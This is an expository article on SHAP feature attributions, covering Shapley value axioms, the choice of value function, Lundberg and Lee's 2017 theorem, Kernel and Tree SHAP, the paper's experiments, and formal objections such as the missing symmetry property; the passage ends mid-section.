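# SHAP: Lundberg and Lee's framework for explaining model predictions, and the formal objections to its scores

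## Feature attribution and the Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine learning model. It gives each input a number, which may be negative, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented it as a framework that unifies six earlier methods. The numbers come from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to split the gains of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it.

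Explanations of this kind are now common. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Lundberg and Lee co-wrote, counts 24 distinct algorithms for computing them. Part of the demand comes from the law. In the United States, for instance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they turn an applicant down.

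### Models, features and predictions

A lender that wants to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay can fit a *model* to its records of past borrowers. The model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers describing an applicant and returns one number, here a credit score. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, such as income, debt, or years at the present address. The score for a particular applicant is the model's *prediction*. A *feature attribution* explains that prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution.

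Even in a simple model, a feature's contribution depends on the point of comparison. Suppose the score is 10 points, plus half a point for every thousand dollars of income, minus 0.8 of a point for every thousand dollars of debt. An applicant with an income of 60,000 dollars and a debt of 20,000 scores 10 + 30 − 16 = 24. Crediting income with +30 and debt with −16 is correct, but the +30 implicitly compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, a point Chen and colleagues make about linear models generally. An average applicant, with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 15,000, scores 23. Compared with that person, the first applicant's income contributes +5 and debt −4, which is also correct.

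Lenders can also use models with no single coefficient for each feature, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. In such a model, extra income may raise the score a lot when debt is low and hardly at all when debt is high. Part of the score then depends on income and debt jointly, so anyone who wants one number per feature needs a rule for dividing that part between them.

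### Cooperative games

Game theorists study the same division problem with people in place of features. A *cooperative game* consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives every subset $S$ of players, called a *coalition*, a number $v(S)$, called its worth, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes $v(S)$ as the amount that the coalition can be sure of winning whatever everybody else does. Game theorists call $v$ the characteristic function; in the literature on explaining models, the usual term is *value function*.

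Chen and colleagues use the example of a company, where $v(S)$ is the profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ come to work. If employee $i$ joins a group $S$ already at work, profit changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, which is the *marginal contribution* of $i$ to $S$. But $i$ has many marginal contributions, one for each group that might already be there.

In a company with two employees, Ana alone would earn the company 40, Ben alone would earn it 20, and together they earn 100. If Ana arrives first, she adds 40 and Ben then adds 60. If Ben arrives first, he adds 20 and Ana then adds 80. The Shapley value treats both orders as equally likely and averages each person's contributions, which gives Ana (40 + 80)/2 = 60 and Ben (60 + 20)/2 = 40. These shares add up to 100 because the contributions in each order do.

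For $n$ players the same rule reads

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders of arrival and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in the order $\pi$. This is the *Shapley value* of player $i$. Many orders put the same set $S$ ahead of $i$: the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$. Collecting those orders turns the average into a weighted sum over coalitions,

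$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big].$$

The weights vary with coalition size so that each size counts equally in total. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-player coalitions has weight 1/6, and the pair has weight 1/3.

One of Shapley's examples shows the effect. Some players hold a left glove each and others a right glove, a pair sells for one dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. With one glove of each kind, each player's value is 0.5. If a third player joins with a second right glove, the holder of the left glove completes a pair in every order except the two in which they arrive first, so their value is 4/6. Each holder of a right glove completes a pair in only one of the six orders (left glove first, this player second), so their value is 1/6. Shapley remarks that in a competitive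 market the price of the surplus gloves would fall to zero, but the Shapley value still gives both of their owners a share, even though either right glove can replace the other.

### Shapley's axioms and Young's alternative

Averaging over orders is one of many possible rules. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, try another on a game with three players. Alone, the players are worth 1, 2 and 4; the coalition {1, 2} is worth 3, {1, 3} is worth 5, {2, 3} is worth 7, and all three together are worth 8. If each player's share is the average worth of the coalitions that include that player, the shares are 4.25, 5 and 6. They total 15.25, nearly twice the 8 there is to divide. The rule can also change a player's share when that player's contribution stays the same. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to every coalition, and still does if player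 2 becomes more productive and raises the worth of all of player 2's coalitions by 3, yet player 1's share rises from 4.25 to 5.75.

Requirements on the rule, or axioms, exclude such results. The standard list, which Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives in plain words, has four entries:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to $v(N)$, the worth of the coalition of everybody.
- Symmetry: players who play identical parts in the game have equal values.
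- Dummy: a player who never adds anything to any coalition has the value zero.
- Additivity: if the worth of every coalition in one game is the sum of its worths in two other games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in those two.

By Shapley's theorem, the formula above is the only rule that meets all four axioms. His 1953 paper listed three. Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, gives them as symmetry, additivity and a broader version of efficiency that applies to any coalition containing every player who affects the payoff. Narahari (2012) shows in *The Shapley Value* that this broader version covers both efficiency and the dummy axiom, so the two lists are equivalent. Gevaert and Saeys instead call the zero-value requirement "Null" and keep "Dummy" for a stronger one, under which a player who always adds the same amount receives that amount.

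The short proof of uniqueness starts with simple games in which a coalition is worth 1 if it includes every member of a group $R$ and 0 otherwise. Players outside $R$ never add anything, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. Players inside $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to 1. Each member of $R$ must therefore get $1/|R|$. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games in exactly one way, so additivity extends the result to every game.

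The game in Gevaert and Saeys's example is 1 times the simple game for player 1, plus 2 times that for player 2, plus 4 times that for player 3, plus 1 times the simple game for the pair {2, 3}, because players 2 and 3 are worth one unit more together than apart. They split that extra unit equally, so the Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8. Making player 2 more productive would leave player 1's value at 1.

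The Shapley value is unique only relative to its list of axioms. Without efficiency, other rules also satisfy the remaining axioms, including the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight regardless of size. In the game with one left glove and two right gloves, where a pair sells for $1, the Banzhaf value assigns $0.75 to the left glove and $0.25 to each right glove, for a total of $1.25.

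Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness. Narahari defends linearity, a close relative, with the example of a cricket match in which the toss matters. A player's expected share before the toss should equal the average of the shares after winning and after losing it, weighted by the chances of each. That is reasonable for players facing a gamble, but it is less obvious why someone dividing a fixed sum should care about hypothetical games.

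The game theorist H. Peyton Young found a way to do without additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1985, keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with *strong monotonicity*. Take two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players. If

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\;\ge\;w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\quad\text{for every } S \text{ without } i,$$

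then player $i$'s value in $v$ must be at least as large as in $w$. In other words, a player whose contributions have all risen or stayed level must not lose by it. The Shapley value is again the only rule that qualifies, and strong monotonicity is the model for the consistency property that Lundberg and Lee later required of SHAP.

The dummy axiom follows easily. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency force every player's value to be zero. A player who never adds anything in some other game has the same marginal contributions there as in the zero game. Strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's values in the two games are equal, and both are zero. Hart calls it "surprising" that additivity follows as well. Young's proof breaks a game into the simple games described above and works by induction on the number needed. Removing the simple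 game for a group $R$ doesn't change the marginal contributions of players outside $R$, so their values stay the same. Players who belong to every group are interchangeable, so they get equal values, and efficiency determines the amount. Hart and Young both note that the argument doesn't need the full inequality, only that a player's value depends solely on that player's own marginal contributions.

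### From a model to a game

The Shapley value can't be applied to the lender's model until someone decides what the model's output is when a feature is absent. If income and debt are the players and the credit score is the sum to divide, the game needs a worth for every coalition, including {income} alone, but the lender's function $f$ returns a score only for a complete list of numbers. The Shapley formula can't supply the missing worths, because it takes a complete $v$ as its input.

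Three choices are common. Here $x$ is the applicant whose score we want to explain, $x_S$ is that applicant's values on the features in $S$, $\bar S$ is the set of remaining features, and $X$ is an applicant drawn at random from the data.

The *conditional value function* averages the model's output over applicants who match $x$ on the known features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

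The *marginal value function* keeps $x_S$ and fills in the absent features from the whole population, whether or not they fit the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The *baseline value function* fills them in from one chosen reference applicant $b$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S}).$$

The marginal version is also called "interventional". Chen and colleagues explain that the intervention changes the numbers given to the model, not the applicant's real income or debt.

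In all three versions, $v(\emptyset)$ is usually nonzero, such as the average score. Subtracting it from every $v(S)$ restores the game-theoretic convention that the empty set has value zero and leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. By efficiency, the features' Shapley values then add up to $f(x)-v(\emptyset)$, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the starting point.

A made-up case with two yes-or-no features illustrates the three. A model estimates the chance of repayment as 80% for an applicant with a high income and a house, 60% for a high income without a house, 30% for a house without a high income, and 20% for neither. Of ten past applicants, four had both, four had neither, one had only a high income, and one had only a house. The prediction to explain is for an applicant with both, and the baseline is an applicant with neither.

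| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v$(income) | $v$(house) | $v$(both) | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 49 | 76 | 70 | 80 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Marginal | 49 | 70 | 55 | 80 | 23 | 8 |
| Baseline | 20 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 45 | 15 |

The three definitions give different values in the second column of worths. Four of the five applicants with a high income own a house, so the conditional average is (4 × 80 + 60)/5 = 76. Only half of the whole population owns one, so the marginal average is (80 + 60)/2 = 70. The baseline applicant has no house, so the baseline worth is 60. Chen and colleagues note that computing baseline Shapley values against each member of the population and averaging them gives the marginal Shapley values. With these ten applicants as baselines, the averages are 23 and 8, which match the marginal values.

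Researchers had been choosing ways to handle absent features for years before SHAP. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) applied Shapley values to linear regression with correlated features, removing a feature by retraining the model without it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided retraining by averaging over sampled values of the absent features. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) independently proposed a sampling method that Lundberg and Lee describe as "nearly identical" to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's.

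## The 2017 paper: three properties, one theorem and a choice of game

By 2017 researchers had several methods that explain a prediction with one number per feature, and the methods often disagreed. Lundberg and Lee set out to show how the methods are related and which one to prefer. They combine a theorem about how to divide a prediction among its features, once every coalition of features has a worth, with a proposal for what those worths should be. The theorem applies to any choice of worths, so the proposal has to be justified separately.

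### Explanations as small linear models

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model, the *explanation model* $g$, which approximates the original model $f$ around one input $x$. The inputs of $g$ are lists $z'$ of $M$ zeros and ones, where 1 marks a feature as present and 0 marks it as absent. A mapping $h_x$ converts each list into an input for $f$. For the repayment model with its two yes-or-no features, the list (1, 0) could stand for someone with the applicant's high income and the baseline's value for the absent feature, which is no house. The list for $x$ itself is $x'$, so $h_x(x')=x$.

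An *additive feature attribution method*, by their Definition 1, is one whose explanation model has the form

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i .$$

The explanation model adds $\phi_i$ to the base $\phi_0$ for each present feature, whatever else is present, so its output can differ from the real model's when only some features are present. In the repayment example with a baseline, the base was 20 and the Shapley values were 45 for income and 15 for the house. The explanation model therefore gives 20 for neither feature, 65 for income alone, 35 for the house alone and 80 for both. The real model gives 20, 60, 30 and 80. It adds 10 extra points for people who have both, and the explanation model can only split those points between the two features.

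Six existing methods fit the definition. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, switches parts of an input on and off and fits a linear model to the results. In a text, switching a word off sets its count to zero. In an image, LIME works with patches called superpixels and replaces an absent patch with an average of neighbouring pixels. It then picks the $g$ that minimises

$$L(f,g,\pi_{x'})+\Omega(g),$$

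where $L$ is the error of $g$ over a sample of on-off lists, $\pi_{x'}$ is a *kernel* that decides how much each list counts, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated explanations.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, explains a neural network's output by comparing it with the output for a reference input $r$, which the user chooses to represent a typical, uninformative case. The method works backwards through the network to give each input feature a share of the difference $f(x)-f(r)$. The shares add up to that difference, so they serve as the $\phi_i$, with $\phi_0=f(r)$. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method by Bach and colleagues, is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activation of every neuron set to zero. The other three methods already used Shapley values: Lipovetsky and Conklin's retraining method, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and a similar method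 by Datta, Sen and Zick.

Definition 1 puts no condition on the numbers $\phi_i$, so any procedure that returns a base and one number per feature qualifies. The paper uses three properties to separate good attributions from bad ones.

### The three properties and Theorem 1

*Local accuracy* requires the explanation model to match the original model at the input being explained:

$$f(x)=g(x')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i x'_i .$$

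The published version adds the condition that $\phi_0=f(h_x(0))$, the output with every feature absent. Lundberg and Lee's preprint lacks this condition, without which the equation would allow an explanation that assigns the whole prediction to $\phi_0$ and zero to every feature. With $\phi_0$ fixed, local accuracy is the efficiency axiom of game theory.

*Missingness* requires $\phi_i=0$ whenever $x'_i=0$. A feature absent from the input being explained, such as a word that doesn't occur in the text, gets no credit. The property doesn't apply to a feature that is present but that the model ignores. When every feature is present, as with the loan applicant, it imposes no constraint.

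*Consistency* compares two models, $f$ and $f'$. Write $f_x(S)$ for the output of $f$ when exactly the features in $S$ are present, and $\Delta_i(f,S)=f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)$ for the marginal contribution of feature $i$. Suppose that

$$\Delta_i(f',S)\;\ge\;\Delta_i(f,S)\quad\text{for every coalition } S \text{ without } i.$$

If a model changes from $f$ to $f'$ so that feature $i$ contributes at least as much as before in every situation, the feature's score must not fall, so $\phi_i(f',x) \geq \phi_i(f,x)$.

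Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that an earlier method for decision trees, due to Saabas, breaks this rule. A decision tree leads through a series of questions to a number, here a patient's risk of disease. Saabas's method follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each question with the change in the average output at that step. The paper applies it to two small trees. Model A returns 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough. The table shows the results for a patient with both symptoms when the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common.

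| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for neither, fever only, cough only, both | 0, 0, 0, 80 | 0, 0, 10, 90 |
| Average output | 20 | 25 |
| Saabas: fever, cough | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Shapley: fever, cough | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

Cough has more influence in Model B than in Model A, but its Saabas score drops from 40 to 25. The Saabas method credits the large jump that needs both symptoms to whichever symptom the tree splits on last, which is cough in Model A and fever in Model B. With the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, cough's score rises by 5 and fever's stays the same because its contributions haven't changed.

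Theorem 1 states that only one explanation model has the additive form and satisfies all three properties. If $P$ is the set of features present in the input, its scores are

$$\phi_i(f,x)=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\Big[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\Big]$$

for the features in $P$ and zero for the rest. These are the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition's worth is $f_x(S)$. (The weights printed in the paper count feature $i$ as already present, an error that van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, corrects.)

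Lundberg and Lee took the result from Young's theorem, with consistency in the role of strong monotonicity. Young's theorem also requires symmetry. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), a short forerunner of the paper, listed symmetry as an axiom. The 2017 paper drops it as redundant, which van Batenburg shows to be a mistake.

From the theorem, Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. All six methods satisfy the third property, missingness. This criticism applies to LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, whose designers had chosen their rules by intuition. As Lundberg and Lee state, the method that satisfies all three properties is unique only for a given mapping $h_x$.

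### The choice of game

To deal with absent features, Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional value function, $E[f(z)\mid z_S]$, where $z$ is an input drawn from the data. SHAP values, or SHAP scores, are the Shapley values of the game this function defines, and their base is the average prediction, $E[f(z)]$.

The reasons in the paper are practical. Most models can't process an input with gaps in it, so an expectation over the gaps takes the place of the missing output. The definition also stays close to the three older Shapley methods, and it allows the authors to present LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as approximations to the same quantity. They make that connection through a chain of four expressions:

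$$
\begin{aligned}
f(h_x(z')) &= E[f(z)\mid z_S] && \text{(definition)}\\
&= E_{z_{\bar S}\mid z_S}[f(z)] && \text{(average over the absent features, given the known ones)}\\
&\approx E_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)] && \text{(if features are independent)}\\
&\approx f\big([z_S,\,E[z_{\bar S}]]\big) && \text{(if the model is also linear)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line is the marginal value function. The fourth is a baseline value function that uses the average of the data as its reference input and needs only one model run per coalition.

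The ten past applicants in the repayment example show how much the shortcuts can change the scores. On the conditional definition, income scored 18.5 and the house 12.5. Assuming independence changes the scores to 23 and 8, because the marginal average ignores that high income and home ownership went together in eight of the ten cases. The last step uses the average input, so the model has to accept fractions. Suppose it is the formula $20+40a+10b+10ab$, where $a$ (high income) and $b$ (house) are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half the applicants have a high income and half have a house, so $a$ and $b$ both average 0.5. The starting point falls from 49 to 47.5, and the scores become 23.75 and 8.75.

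Each of the later lines, which Lundberg and Lee call approximations, also defines a game, and that game's Shapley values satisfy the axioms exactly, as Chen and colleagues point out for the different variants. Checking local accuracy therefore cannot reveal a poor approximation, since 18.5 + 12.5 and 23 + 8 both equal 31. Conditional averages are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee suggested the marginal version for practical use. Researchers still dispute which of the two is right.

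### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley value formula requires the worth of every coalition, and $M$ features have $2^M$ coalitions. Kernel SHAP, the paper's main new algorithm, estimates all the scores together from a sample of coalitions. It works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs.

The idea comes from LIME. LIME's explanation model is additive, so if its fitted coefficients met the three properties they would have to be Shapley values. With LIME's usual kernel and penalty they don't. Theorem 2 of the paper gives settings that do work: no penalty, a squared error, and the kernel

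$$\pi_{x'}(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. LIME's kernel favours lists close to the full input. This *Shapley kernel* is symmetric, and it gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven. There are far more coalitions of seven, however (6,435 against 15), and as a group they have a quarter of the weight of the single features.

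The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition, so their weights are infinite. An infinite weight allows no error, so $g$ has to match the model exactly for both coalitions. In practice, the program requires that $\phi_0$ equal the worth of the empty coalition and that the scores add up to $f(x)-\phi_0$.

Two features are few enough to do the regression by hand. In the marginal version of the repayment example the worths are 49 for no features, 70 for income, 55 for the house and 80 for both. The constraints give $\phi_0=49$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=31$. The remaining coalitions, income alone and house alone, have equal weight, so the regression minimises

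$$(49+\phi_1-70)^2+(49+\phi_2-55)^2 .$$

Without the constraint, the best values would be 21 and 6, which add up to 27. Splitting the missing 4 points equally keeps the squared error smallest and gives 23 and 8, the same Shapley values found earlier by averaging over orders.

If the regression instead uses a LIME-style kernel that halves a list's weight for each absent feature, and has no constraints, it gives a base of about 47.2 and scores of about 23.7 and 8.7. These add up to 79.6, while the model returns 80. The gap is small here because the model is nearly additive. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee fitted LIME to a decision tree with ten features and found effects with the opposite sign to the Shapley values.

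With more features, the program draws $n$ coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and computes the worth $v$ of each one. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution in closed form. With each sampled coalition as a column $z_k$ of zeros and ones, let

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_k z_k z_k^{T},\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_k z_k\big(v(z_k)-v(\emptyset)\big).$$

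The estimated scores are

$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{T}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-\big(v(N)-v(\emptyset)\big)}{\mathbf 1^{T}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $N$ is the full set of features. The term $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$ is ordinary least squares, and the fraction is the correction that makes the total come out right.

The 2017 paper gave no guidance on how many samples are enough. Covert and Lee proved that the estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows, provided the game's values are bounded. They couldn't prove or disprove that the estimates are unbiased for a finite sample, so they built a version that provably is and ran both 250 times on one prediction from census data. The original had almost no bias and varied much less from run to run, so they recommend it. They also found an improvement that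 takes little extra computation, *paired sampling*, in which the program evaluates each coalition it draws together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. A later paper, *Shapley Values* (2025), proves that pairing helps for Kernel SHAP itself.

Kernel SHAP doesn't always converge fastest. Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on three datasets, and the paired version of Kernel SHAP converged first on the two with 10 and 79 features. On the third, with 280 features, methods that concentrate samples on the features with the most variable contributions did better.

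### Versions for particular kinds of model

Sampling is unnecessary when the structure of the model is simple enough. For a linear model $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$ with independent features, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[x_i]),$$

the coefficient times the distance from the average. This is *Linear SHAP*, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko had noted before. For the lender's linear credit score, it gives the +5 and −4 of the comparison with an average applicant. Lundberg and Lee print the base as $\phi_0=b$, which is a slip. The lender's constant is 10, and 10 + 5 − 4 is 11, while the applicant's score is 24. The base has to be the average prediction, 23.

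*Deep SHAP* adapts DeepLIFT to estimate SHAP scores for neural networks. It splits the network into small components whose SHAP scores are easy to compute, such as a weighted sum or a function of one variable. For each component, it divides an input's score by the input's distance from its average to get a multiplier. It then passes the multipliers backwards through the network using the chain rule. If one unit of income raises a neuron by 2 and one unit of that neuron raises the output by 3, the multiplier for that path is 6. Deep SHAP adds up the multipliers from all the paths. The method is fast but inexact, because it treats the links between components as linear.

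The paper offers *Max SHAP* for one useful component, the maximum of several inputs. Sorting the inputs first cuts the work from the order of $M2^M$ steps to $M^2$. A reviewer found that the draft algorithm failed when the inputs had different reference values, and Lundberg and Lee corrected it before publication.

The most important of the special versions, *Tree SHAP*, came slightly later and applies to models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) contains its first form, and the 2018 paper develops it. To find the worth of a coalition, the algorithm runs the input through each tree. It follows the input's branch when a split uses a known feature, and takes both branches when the feature is absent, weighting them by the share of training cases that went each way. Doing this separately for every coalition would again take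 exponential time, so Tree SHAP goes down the tree once and records what proportion of coalitions of each size reaches each leaf. It records the sizes separately because the Shapley weights depend on them.

For a model with $M$ features and $T$ trees of at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, Tree SHAP reduces the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, the factor $2^M$ is about $10^{30}$, while $D^2$ is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report that Tree SHAP explains a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used programs for building these models, also include it.

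The branch-weighting rule only estimates the conditional average. It uses the cases that reached each question in the tree, and these need not be the cases that match the known features. Chen and colleagues therefore classify this version as biased. A second version, *interventional* Tree SHAP, computes marginal scores exactly for a given set of background cases. A user who asks for "the SHAP values" of a tree model can thus get either estimated conditional scores or marginal scores, depending on a setting.

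### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee tested their proposal in three ways. They first tested its efficiency on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For a single input to each tree, they estimated the scores with Kernel SHAP, with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method and with LIME, repeating every estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP came close to the true Shapley values with fewer runs of the model than the sampling method, and LIME could converge on clearly different values. The version of Kernel SHAP in this test used a debiased lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients towards zero. That should suit a tree with 97 unused features, so the second tree was a favourable case. Chen and colleagues' later comparison suggests that the conclusion holds up reasonably well on real data.

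For the second test, the authors assumed that a good explanation should agree with one from a person who understands the model. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirty people saw a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They had to divide the 2 points of a patient with both symptoms between fever and cough. If fever comes first, it adds 5 and cough then subtracts 3. In the other order, the roles reverse. Each symptom's Shapley value is therefore (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which was also the most common answer.

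Another 52 people read a story about three men who took a quiz and together earned a dollar for each correct answer given by the best scorer among them. The first man got 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so the group earned 5 dollars. If the first man arrives before the second, he brings in all 5 dollars and the second adds nothing. If the second arrives first, he brings in 4 dollars and the first adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives the first man 3 dollars and the second 2, while the third gets nothing. People most often chose this division too. Lundberg and Lee report that in both games people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods.

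The sickness score game is the less informative of the two. Fever and cough contribute identically to the score, so any rule that treats them alike and divides exactly 2 points between them must give each 1. The result counts against methods whose scores don't add up to the total, but it can't favour the Shapley value over other symmetric rules that do. The same applies to a follow-up in which Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60-point rise in risk in Model A between fever and cough. Most split it equally, as symmetry requires.

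The quiz is a better test because other recognisable rules give different answers. Sharing the 5 dollars in proportion to correct answers would give about 2.78 and 2.22, and another rule would give everything to the winner. People preferred 3, 2 and 0, which is some evidence that the Shapley value matches a common sense of fair division. But this evidence is about games whose worths everybody can see. Participants knew what each man would have earned alone, and "no fever" is an obvious meaning for an absent fever. With a lender's model, the worth of knowing income but not debt depends on a choice of value function, and participants did not face that choice in either story.

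A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper objected that the cases had been "chosen to favor SHAP" and offered one that counts against it. Some neurons in image networks give a positive output only if the image matches a pattern well enough, and otherwise give zero. When such a neuron returns zero, a person might well say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP can give positive scores to the pixels that fit the pattern and negative scores to the rest. In a two-pixel example, the output is 1 if both pixels are bright and 0 otherwise. The image has only the first pixel bright and the reference has only the second, so both produce 0. But putting the image's first pixel into the reference makes both pixels bright and raises the output to 1, so the Shapley values are +0.5 and −0.5. These scores can be defended as a record of two influences that cancel, though it is doubtful that most people would assign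 them.

An explanation can also match people's intuition without being useful to them. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) measured both. In most cases, the model was right and its SHAP explanations agreed strongly with the contributions that people assigned on their own. Yet the explanations made no statistically significant difference to how well participants processed the alerts. The estimated effect was 0.12 (95% interval −0.71 to 0.96), so a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible. Evidence of this kind is still scarce, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit that compares standard benchmarks for Shapley explanations with 3,735 recorded interactions between people and AI.

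The paper's third experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Lundberg and Lee applied each method to a neural network that recognises the digits, to find which pixels of an 8 most distinguish it from a 3. They blanked out 20% of the pixels based on each method's scores and measured how far the network's log odds (a logarithmic scale for probabilities) moved from 8 towards 3. Over 20 random images, the log odds moved further for methods whose scores were closer to SHAP values. One of these methods was a new version of DeepLIFT, which its designers had revised with Shapley values in mind.

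This supports the claim that SHAP scores identify pixels that matter to the network. But blanking out pixels and recording the change is close to how SHAP scores are computed, so the test favours methods like SHAP. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because SHAP and LIME were applied to the network's final output, while both versions of DeepLIFT were applied to a normalised form of the layer before it.

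### The spread of the method

Lundberg and Lee released their code with the paper, and SHAP soon became better known as software than as a theorem. The package implements the kernel, linear, deep and tree versions and also plots the scores. One of its standard plots goes back to the 2016 paper. Red bars mark features that raise a prediction above the average, blue bars mark features that lower it, and the length of each bar shows the size of the feature's score. Lundberg and Lee turned these plots on their side and stacked them for a whole census dataset, where the model had to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Marital status was the strongest predictor, so they suspected that many people had reported a couple's joint income.

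Developers still maintain the package. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list version 0.52.0, dated 28 May 2026, which includes fixes to the tree explainer. A ranking of Python packages shows *shap* with 12.3 million downloads in 30 days and about 25,000 stars on GitHub. Automated systems make an unknown share of these downloads, so there must be fewer users than downloads.

He and Shaposhnik counted more than 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper by May 2025, and they point to work in *Science*, *Nature Machine Intelligence* and *Management Science* that relied on SHAP. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote that passage in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* as a reason for concern. They hold that the definition of the scores is flawed and that researchers ought to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP.

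## Do the three properties leave only one method?

Theorem 1 leaves out symmetry, the requirement that features with identical roles get identical scores, because Lundberg and Lee mistakenly thought that consistency implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They take the model $f(x)=x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. Each feature equals 1 with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other two. The three features have identical roles, and the Shapley value gives each about 1/3. But a different method that also meets all three properties gives almost all of the credit to the third feature.

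### Crediting features in one fixed order

Because the features are independent, the conditional and marginal value functions are the same here. If a coalition contains $k$ of the three features, the product is 1 only when the other $3-k$ also equal 1, so the coalition's value is $\varepsilon^{3-k}$. The value rises from $\varepsilon^3$ with no features to $\varepsilon^2$ with one, $\varepsilon$ with two, and 1 with all three.

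Instead of averaging over all six orders of arrival, the rival method uses a single one, first $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$, and keeps to it for every model. Its scores are

$$\phi_1=\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3,\qquad \phi_2=\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2,\qquad \phi_3=1-\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ these are about 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.99, and they approach (0, 0, 1) as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

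Local accuracy holds because each feature's contribution is the worth after adding that feature minus the worth just before. When the contributions are summed, the intermediate worths cancel, leaving $1-\varepsilon^3$, the prediction minus the base. The same cancellation happens in any model.

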